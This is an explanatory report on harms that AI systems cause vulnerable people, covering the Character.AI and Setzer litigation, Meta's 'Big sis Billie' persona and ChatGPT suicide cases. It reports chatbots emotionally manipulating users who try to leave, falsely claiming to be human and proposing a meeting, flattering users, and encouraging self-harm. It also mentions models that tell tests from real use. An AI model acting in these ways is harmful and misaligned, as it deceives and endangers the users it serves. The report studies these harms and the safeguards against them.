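# Present-Day Harms from AI Systems to Vulnerable People, and Whether Current Safeguards Address Them

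## What harm, vulnerability and safeguards mean, and how cases are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that use the data they receive to work out how to produce text, images, predictions or decisions. Many people choose to use them, for example by asking a chatbot a question. Others are affected without choosing to be, such as when a benefits office uses AI to score their claim, an app sets their pay, or a classmate puts their photograph into an image generator. Families, regulators, prosecutors and workers have linked AI systems to suicides, delusions, sexual images of people who never consented, fraud, wrongful benefit investigations, and badly paid or traumatic work. Courts and researchers have established some of these links, while others are still accusations.

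These cases raise the questions of whether present safeguards protect the people most exposed to harm from AI and, if they are weak, whether that is evidence about how later, more capable AI will turn out. Answering the second question depends on getting the present cases right, which takes care with terms and evidence.

### Harm, vulnerability and exploitation

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a usable list of harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI incident" is an event in which AI has led to such harm, and an "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

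A vulnerable person is someone whose age, health, poverty, legal status or situation makes a harm more likely or harder to escape. The condition may be temporary. For example, an adult may be vulnerable in the month after a bereavement but not a year later. Children are vulnerable in both ways. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), who coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving minors in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, point out that children are easier to persuade than adults and quicker to follow bad advice from something that presents itself as a tutor. Children also depend on other people to get them out of trouble. Often the child who is harmed did not accept the terms of service or choose the settings, and cannot bring a complaint.

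Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person's weakness or lack of alternatives for someone else's gain. A swindler who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her mother is exploiting the mother. Much of the harm to vulnerable people is not exploitation. For example, a welfare office whose software wrongly flags a claimant as a likely cheat may harm her just as much, even if nobody profits.

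### Three routes from an AI system to a harm

Sometimes the harm comes from the system's own behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. A system may also cause harm while working exactly as its makers intended. For example, a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship, may leave a lonely user worse off.

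People find it hard not to imagine a person behind fluent text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose calling this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Their review suggests that people may respond to software as if it had a mind even when they know it is software. If so, an on-screen notice that reads "this is an AI" protects people less than it seems to.

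Someone can also use an AI system to harm another person. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used a commercial "nudification" app on ordinary photographs of girls at their school and shared the results. The girls had never used the app, so no warning, age setting or parental control on their own accounts could have helped them. Protection had to come from limits on what the app would generate or from binding rules for the people who use it.

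Some harms involve work. Data workers label data, rate model outputs or review harmful content for AI systems. Other workers are under algorithmic management, which means that software assigns, prices, monitors or ends their work. Even when the software runs perfectly, workers may complain about pay, exposure to disturbing material or unexplained dismissal.

### How developers make a chatbot, and what a classifier does

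Every modern chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers ("weights") used to predict what comes next in a text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes how these models are made. Developers and data workers first collect and clean text from across the internet. In "pre-training", the model predicts how a passage continues, and a program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, to produce a "base model". The base model has learned a great deal about how text is written, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful or kind and will continue a threatening message as readily as a recipe.

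After a model's initial training, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on people's ratings. Raters compare several answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a large part of why a chatbot declines some requests or suggests a crisis line. But what raters like can differ from what is good for a user. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

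Training of this sort makes a safe answer likely but does not guarantee one, so developers put more protections around the model. A model such as GPT-5 is one part of a product such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI built from several models, a chat interface, web access and other components. Such a product may include a filter that blocks dangerous messages from the user or the model.

Many of these filters are classifiers, which are programs that sort messages, images or people into categories such as "at risk" or "not at risk". Typically, a classifier learns from examples people have already labelled, gives each new case a score, and acts when the score passes a threshold someone has chosen. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

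When a classifier looks for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if it is very accurate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025: in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 in every million users. A classifier that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,485 users who show the signs and 9,985 who do not, so about seven in eight flags would be wrong. The same problem arises in searching for a few dishonest benefit claimants among many honest ones.

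The harm depends heavily on what happens after an AI system flags someone. At a Baltimore-area high school in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary. It became serious because no human had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

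A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, detect or repair a harm. It can be a product feature, a company rule, a law, a regulator's action or a right to compensation. Almost every company can truthfully claim to have safeguards under this wide definition, so we consider separately whether a safeguard exists, whether it works when tested, whether anyone enforces it, and whether a person it failed gets a remedy.

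Jiao and colleagues describe a typical companion app that would pass if safeguards only had to exist, even though a child can get past all of them. The app store gives it an age rating, the provider asks users their age and often asks for a parent's consent, and company policy bans sexual material involving minors. But a child can enter a false birthday, and the store's rating has no effect on what the chatbot writes once the child is using it. Safety testers have scored the model one reply at a time, while dependence can build up over weeks without any single reply breaking a rule.

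Safeguards need enforcement as well as good design. Amazon let parents request the deletion of their children's Alexa voice recordings but kept recordings after parents had asked, and in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the company. Much of the field has no comparable enforcement. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary. Existing reporting laws are narrow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, applies to a handful of developers and covers catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, so it would not cover a wrongly stopped benefit payment.

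A remedy may be money, a corrected record or a restored job. In court, winning one often depends on whether the company owed the victim a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Remedies come after the harm, and there is no real remedy for a death. They still deserve a separate question, because a failed safeguard is better if it at least compensates the victim.

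### What each kind of evidence can show

An allegation is what a complaint or witness asserts, while a finding is what a court, regulator or study has established. Public lists of AI harms mix the two. The AI Incident Database, built mostly from news reports that contributors send in, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. In one of its 2026 entries, the company Eightfold AI "allegedly" scored job applicants in secret, and the wording suggests that nobody has yet ruled on the claim. Another entry, which also counts as one incident, concerns a lawyer whom a court sanctioned over false citations from ChatGPT.

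Much of the detail in the best-known cases comes from lawsuits, since a complaint can quote chat logs and a court can order a company to hand over documents. But a complaint is one side's account, and a settlement usually ends the case before anyone makes a finding. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, points out that filing rates reflect the legal market's response to AI as much as the underlying harm.

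Only companies know how many people use their systems and have a full record of what those systems did, and they choose what to publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that when developers keep incident records internal, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold the developers to account. Even mandatory disclosures leave out many incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings are meant to inform investors, so they include harm to other people only if it threatens the company's finances.

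Researchers can run controlled tests without relying on the company. They can send the same scripted messages to several chatbots, or pose as a thirteen-year-old, and anyone can repeat the test. A test shows what a system does under those conditions, but it cannot show that a particular reply injured a particular person. Good results also may not carry over to ordinary use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

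An audit looks further inside a system, at its records or its error rates for different groups of people. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that audit data from the organisations that run these systems is the most direct way to learn how many total cases produced a given number of failures. Audits can also change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite one that made error gaps public, after which AI providers narrowed them. However, it is difficult to get the access that an audit requires.

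### Why reported incidents are not rates

By mid-November 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,828. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* was more than ten times as large, with about 18,935 entries at around the same time. By early December the OECD total had grown to about 19,660, an increase of about thirty a day. Both collections rely mainly on news reports.

The difference is mostly in how the two databases are built. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database. At the OECD's monitor, language models read news summaries and sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD does not independently verify the reports, and the monitor is likely to record an article as a new event if it appears more than four days after the event it describes. Including hazards also raises the total. In early December the list included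 a speech by the head of MI6, an appeal by Bill Gates to the US Congress, and two entries for the same Bitcoin sell-off. Allmendinger and colleagues screened out reports without actual harm and merged duplicates across three databases, including the OECD's, which left 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

Trends in incident counts are no more reliable than totals. Booth (2026), reporting for TIME from the AI Incident Database, found that incident reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 already exceeded the 2024 total. According to a note on the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures how often AI harms people who use it. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how much harm each use does.

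Editors' choices also affect the counts. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, many of them from Kosovo. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) attributes this to Atherton's search of earlier local press coverage after noticing reports of fake election videos there. Of the 148 entries, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and five concerned jobs, pricing and profiling. The low second figure doesn't show that AI does little harm at work, because a harm reaches a database only if someone notices it, blames AI for it, records it and tells a journalist. Slow harms to poor people far from the English-language press tend not to meet all these conditions.

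Turning counts into a rate takes a good deal of estimation. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations with American users about suicidal thoughts or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging the danger or failing to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. To estimate the true scale, they applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to the estimated number of weekly US chatbot users, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the models answered badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. On these assumptions, conversations with bad answers rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of relevant conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with bad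 answers fell from 60% to about a third.

These numbers are rough because OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, which probably makes the totals too high, and because the method assumes that every other chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. The estimate's own simulation gives a 59% chance that use grew while harm per use fell, and about a 10% chance that both grew; the remaining outcomes are inconclusive. Still, chatbots could quite possibly become safer per conversation while giving more dangerous answers in total, and no list of incidents could show that. The estimate also doesn't separate users by age, so it doesn't show whether the answers improved for teenagers, who figure in most of the high-profile suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part.

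## Character.AI and children's attachment to companion chatbots

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the companion app Character.AI in 2021. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide, his mother sued, and her case led to an early US ruling on whether a company can be liable for harm from its chatbot. The company later closed its main feature to children, settled with the family and went bankrupt. No court decided whether the app caused the boy's death.

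### How the app works, and the death of Sewell Setzer

People on Character.AI talk to "characters". Someone, often another user, writes each character's name, greeting and personality description. The app sends these to a language model with the recent conversation, and the model writes the next reply as the character. A character can be a celebrity, a cartoon animal or an invented boyfriend, and some call themselves psychologists or doctors. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit, quotes the company's marketing line "Characters are good at pretending to be real" and puts the app's monthly users at over 20 million.

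Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, started using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that his mental health then declined severely, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He had grown attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and Garcia alleges that their exchanges became romantic and sexual. He died in February 2024. In their last exchange, as quoted in the lawsuit, he asked about coming home to the character and the chatbot urged him to. Neither message mentioned suicide, so a classifier that read them one at a time would have had little to detect. He had written more openly about suicidal thoughts in earlier chats.

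Garcia sued the company, its founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in October 2024. Her hardest task would have been to prove causation, because chat logs from a boy's last months can't show what he would have done without the chats.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

The defendants asked the court to throw the case out before any evidence came in. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would give her a legal claim. In an order signed on 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and dropped Alphabet from the case. She let the other claims go ahead, including those for negligence and defective design.

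Design mattered because US law can hold a maker liable for a defective product even if the maker was not careless, but this rule does not normally cover ideas. The Dispatch says courts refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* as products in lawsuits over a homicide and a suicide, because the claims were about the games' content. In more recent suits against the ride-hailing app Lyft and the dating app Grindr, courts separated an app's design from what people express on it. Conway made the same distinction, holding that Character.AI is a product where the claims concern defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where they concern ideas expressed within it.

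A missing age check is easy to classify as a design problem. A chatbot's declaration of love is harder to classify, since it consists of words but comes from a persona and a model that the company built. Conway wrote that the harmful exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". By that reasoning, nearly any harmful reply could count as a design problem, and a trial would have had to decide how far the reasoning applies.

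The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of the claims. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She left the question open, and according to MLex, a legal news service, the company could still make its case through evidence.

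Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, so its output carries their expression. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise calls the ruling a mistake. The argument has some force, because developers do choose the tone and limits of a chatbot's replies. But nobody at the company chose, or even saw, the sentences that Setzer read, and it is unclear whether general choices about a model make each sentence the company's speech. If the output is protected speech, a plaintiff who objects to what a chatbot wrote faces the same barrier as one who objects to a novel, while a claim about age checks might survive either way.

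Google also stayed in the case. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, because Garcia claimed that Google had contributed technology to the app. Conway also found it plausible that Google had known of the danger, since its employees had allegedly warned before the founders left that people read too much meaning into a model's text. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman notes a weakness in this finding, since the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google did about those warnings. Google denies any role in developing Character.AI's products.

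### Limits on under-18s, and Kentucky's complaint

On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. No law had required the change. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps", more conservative than those of its peers, which was probably true.

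Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, seeking civil penalties and a court order against the company's practices. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot-harm suit by a state. Kentucky alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and that a feature called Stories still gave them romantic and violent scenarios.

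Kentucky also argues that the founders knew the risks. Both had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release, citing safety concerns among other reasons. Asked about that decision in 2023, Shazeer said big companies worried about products that "can say anything" and that a start-up could "just move faster". The state treats these remarks as evidence of wilful disregard. They could equally be an ordinary account of why engineers leave large companies, but they make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble.

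In October 2026 Kentucky's attorney general filed a version of the complaint without its earlier redactions. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes chats from 2025 in which one character insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-injury. If the transcripts are accurate, the app was still producing such replies after Garcia's lawsuit made the danger public. But it is unclear how the chats came about, and Kentucky gives ages for only some of the users.

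Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get similar replies from the app that month and couldn't. This is consistent with the company having improved its filters, but it is weak evidence because the app has a huge number of characters and a model's replies vary between attempts.

### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

Garcia and the defendants told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle in principle. The court closed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The deal took nine months to complete. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court dockets on an app maker's website, reports that the deal was part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. A California probate court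 approved that settlement in July, and a referee approved the individual agreements on 11 October.

The company filed for bankruptcy the next day. Garcia then dismissed her suit with prejudice on 15 October, meaning she cannot bring it again, and three other family suits ended the same way that month. The terms are not on the public docket. As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

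Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's announcement, blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns that the platform would close without a buyer. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the app remove Disney characters because some of the chatbots were what it called "sexually exploitive".

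The other main bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Its backers incorporated it on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid for the app. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

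Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged. A record made to protect a distressed teenager could therefore be sold, and the proposed agreement did not limit how the buyer could use it. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms.

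Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. This is a real concession, and pressure from the states probably helped secure it, but it can only protect children whom the company knows to be children. If a 13-year-old signed up as a 20-year-old, their account and data would presumably be transferred with those of the adults.

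The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. The states worry that the limits on under-18s are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms would not normally inherit old lawsuits, so families who have not yet sued might have to seek compensation from what is left of the company, or from its founders or Google.

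### What makes a companion hard to leave

A companion chatbot combines several features that each seem harmless. The persona gives the user a particular character to miss. Memory makes the relationship seem to have a history. The app includes earlier messages, or facts stored from them, in the model's input for each reply, so a character can ask how yesterday's exam went. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described such memory as capturing "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The chatbot is also always available, unlike a school friend, who sleeps, gets bored and wants to talk about her own problems. A character answers at 3 a.m. and needs nothing in return.

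Some companion apps also press users to stay when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, 2025) examined replies to 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps, with a language model playing the user. Five of the apps sometimes responded with what the paper classes as emotional manipulation. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and some described the character physically holding the user back. Such replies followed 37% of goodbyes on average in those five apps, and about a quarter on Character.AI. The sixth app, Flourish, never used them, so a companion app can evidently work without the tactic.

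The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, which gives companies some commercial reason to avoid them. The experiments involved adults in brief chats, so they don't show how months of such replies would affect a 14-year-old. They also don't show that anyone designed the replies on purpose, since a model can learn to produce clingy replies from romantic fiction or from training that rewards long conversations.

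The most direct test of Character.AI's protections for children is an audit by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative (2025). Adult researchers opened accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and the largest category was sexual exploitation and grooming. The groups campaign for stricter rules, and their testers chose which characters to talk to, so this isn't the rate an average child would encounter. The audit does show that a child's account gave little protection in the months before the company removed open-ended chat.

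### Evidence that companions help, or make no difference

Many people say that companion chatbots help them, and some of the evidence is good. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. The effect recurred daily over a week-long study, and seemed to come mainly from users feeling heard. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A survey of current users can't establish that the app had this effect, since people it made worse may have left. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss these 30 reports while taking individual accounts of harm seriously.

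Longer studies are less encouraging. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. These assignments made little overall difference to loneliness. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

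These findings are compatible. A chatbot may comfort someone in the short term and, over several months, take up time they would have spent making a friend. All of the participants were adults, though, and averages can hide a small group who do very badly. A study of a thousand people that found a modest benefit would probably miss a serious harm to one user in ten thousand. Among 20 million users, that harm would affect 2,000 people.

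### Meta's "Big sis Billie"

Cognitive impairment can also make people vulnerable to chatbots. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta first created with Kendall Jenner. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train and died of his injuries three days later.

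The link between the chatbot and the death is easier to trace here than in Setzer's case, because Wongbandue's family shared the messages and he was on his way to a meeting the chatbot had proposed. No court has decided whether Meta was responsible. Character.AI's users mostly seek out a companion, whereas Meta put its chatbot inside an app he already used to keep up with friends.

Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. They allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, and they did not forbid a chatbot from claiming to be human or suggesting a meeting. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Meta staff had written down and approved what the company would tolerate, whereas lawyers in the Character.AI case have to infer this from the product's behaviour. Meta later paused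 teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

### What the new laws would have changed

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a chat and every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis procedure. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must add break reminders every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

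The notices would probably have done little for Setzer. Character.AI already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, and he reportedly knew that the character wasn't real. A crisis procedure would have had a better chance of helping, because he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts well before the final exchange. Its effect would have depended on the response it triggered. A hotline number that a teenager can swipe away is a weak response, and neither law requires the company to tell a parent.

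For Wongbandue, a notice at the right moment might have mattered more, since he seems to have believed that he was going to meet a woman. But a general label is less likely to convince someone when the chatbot keeps claiming to be real. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human or inviting users to meet would have addressed his case much more directly. California's extra protections for minors would not have covered him.

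In September 2025, after both deaths, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The orders can force companies to provide information that outsiders would not otherwise see, but they don't require any change to a product.

A general duty of care would go further than these rules because it would cover risks that legislators had not thought to list. The company is in the best position to notice that a child is chatting for hours every night, and it can usually respond at little expense. Garcia's negligence claim relied on a duty of this kind and survived the motion to dismiss. Opponents reply that "reasonable steps" is vague, and that a company afraid of lawsuits may cut off every user who mentions sadness, including those whom the app helps. California's governor,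 Gavin Newsom, similarly objected that a stricter bill might amount to a total ban for minors when he vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other serious dangers. Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chat for minors, which suggests that at least one company saw a ban as the safer choice.

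The case for a duty of care towards children seems stronger than the case against it, since the evidence of benefit comes almost entirely from adults. Such a duty would also have given Character.AI a reason to act before a death rather than a year after a lawsuit. But victims who win can collect damages only if the company has money or insurance at the time. The company Kentucky is suing over chats from 2025 is now bankrupt, though the suit also names its two founders personally.

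## ChatGPT and users at risk of suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Unlike Character.AI, ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, and Raine had started using it for schoolwork. OpenAI has since added many protections for users in distress, some of which have done badly in outside tests.

### What Raine's parents allege and how OpenAI answers

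Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from his family when he confided in it, coached him in planning his death, and offered to help him write a note. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They seek damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, refuse requests for methods of self-harm, and warn users that they may become dependent on the chatbot.

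OpenAI filed its answer three months later. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company calls the death a tragedy but argues that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI says ChatGPT pointed Raine to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It also says he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming everyone else, including Raine for breaking its terms of use.

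OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the parents' complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Even the full transcripts may not settle the case, because both sides could be right about what they contain. A chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still give dangerous help on other occasions. The 100 referrals may also count against OpenAI, because they would mean that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger when the company had no parental alerts and did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

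Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts bear on causation. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which need not be the only factor. But courts have often treated suicide as an independent act for which nobody else is liable.

### Why protections weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, acknowledges that the company's protections worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. Classifiers had also let through some replies they should have blocked, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

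OpenAI did not explain the weakening in detail. A likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages it tends to continue in the established tone. Developers also probably have fewer very long conversations to train and test on. The weakening means that someone who has confided in ChatGPT every night for months gets less protection than a student who asks one question about suicide for an essay, even though the person confiding in it needs that protection more.

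OpenAI has since worked on this problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further step called "safety summaries". A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can take them into account in a later chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own tests of suicide and self-harm cases, these updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations.

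These are relative gains, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the share of safe replies in long conversations rose by half, it started at no more than two-thirds, far below 95%. The second test probably used harder conversations than the first, so a reliability figure means little unless the company also shows what it tested.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

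The number of users has since grown, passing 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company claimed over 1 billion in September. If the share has stayed at 0.15%, at least 1.5 million people a week now show such signs. This is only an extrapolation, because OpenAI gave no new share in its February or May updates.

These figures measure how many people at possible risk are talking to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. US government surveys find that about one in twenty adults has seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service this large would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them. City AM's *ChatGPT* raises the question of whether users develop suicidal thoughts because of AI or turn to it when they are already in crisis. Answering that would require following users over time and comparing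 them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

The count is also imprecise. OpenAI warns that detecting enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, which raise the estimate. The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs, so it misses people who just hint at their plans.

Still, at this scale, small differences in ChatGPT's replies could matter a great deal. Nobody knows how often its replies lead to suicide attempts or prevent them, but if bad replies led one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million people to attempt suicide, that would be 120 people a week. If good replies stopped one in 10,000 from making an attempt, they would prevent the same number.

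### The safeguards, from refusal to parental alerts

If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that he wants to die, the first protection is the model's training. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to reply with sympathy. Classifiers also block replies that break OpenAI's rules, with stronger protections for minors.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 followed company policy in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be well below 9%. But OpenAI wrote the policy used to judge the replies, and clinicians who rated the quality of replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

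ChatGPT should then direct the boy to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. A referral is easy to provide at any hour, but he has to make the call himself.

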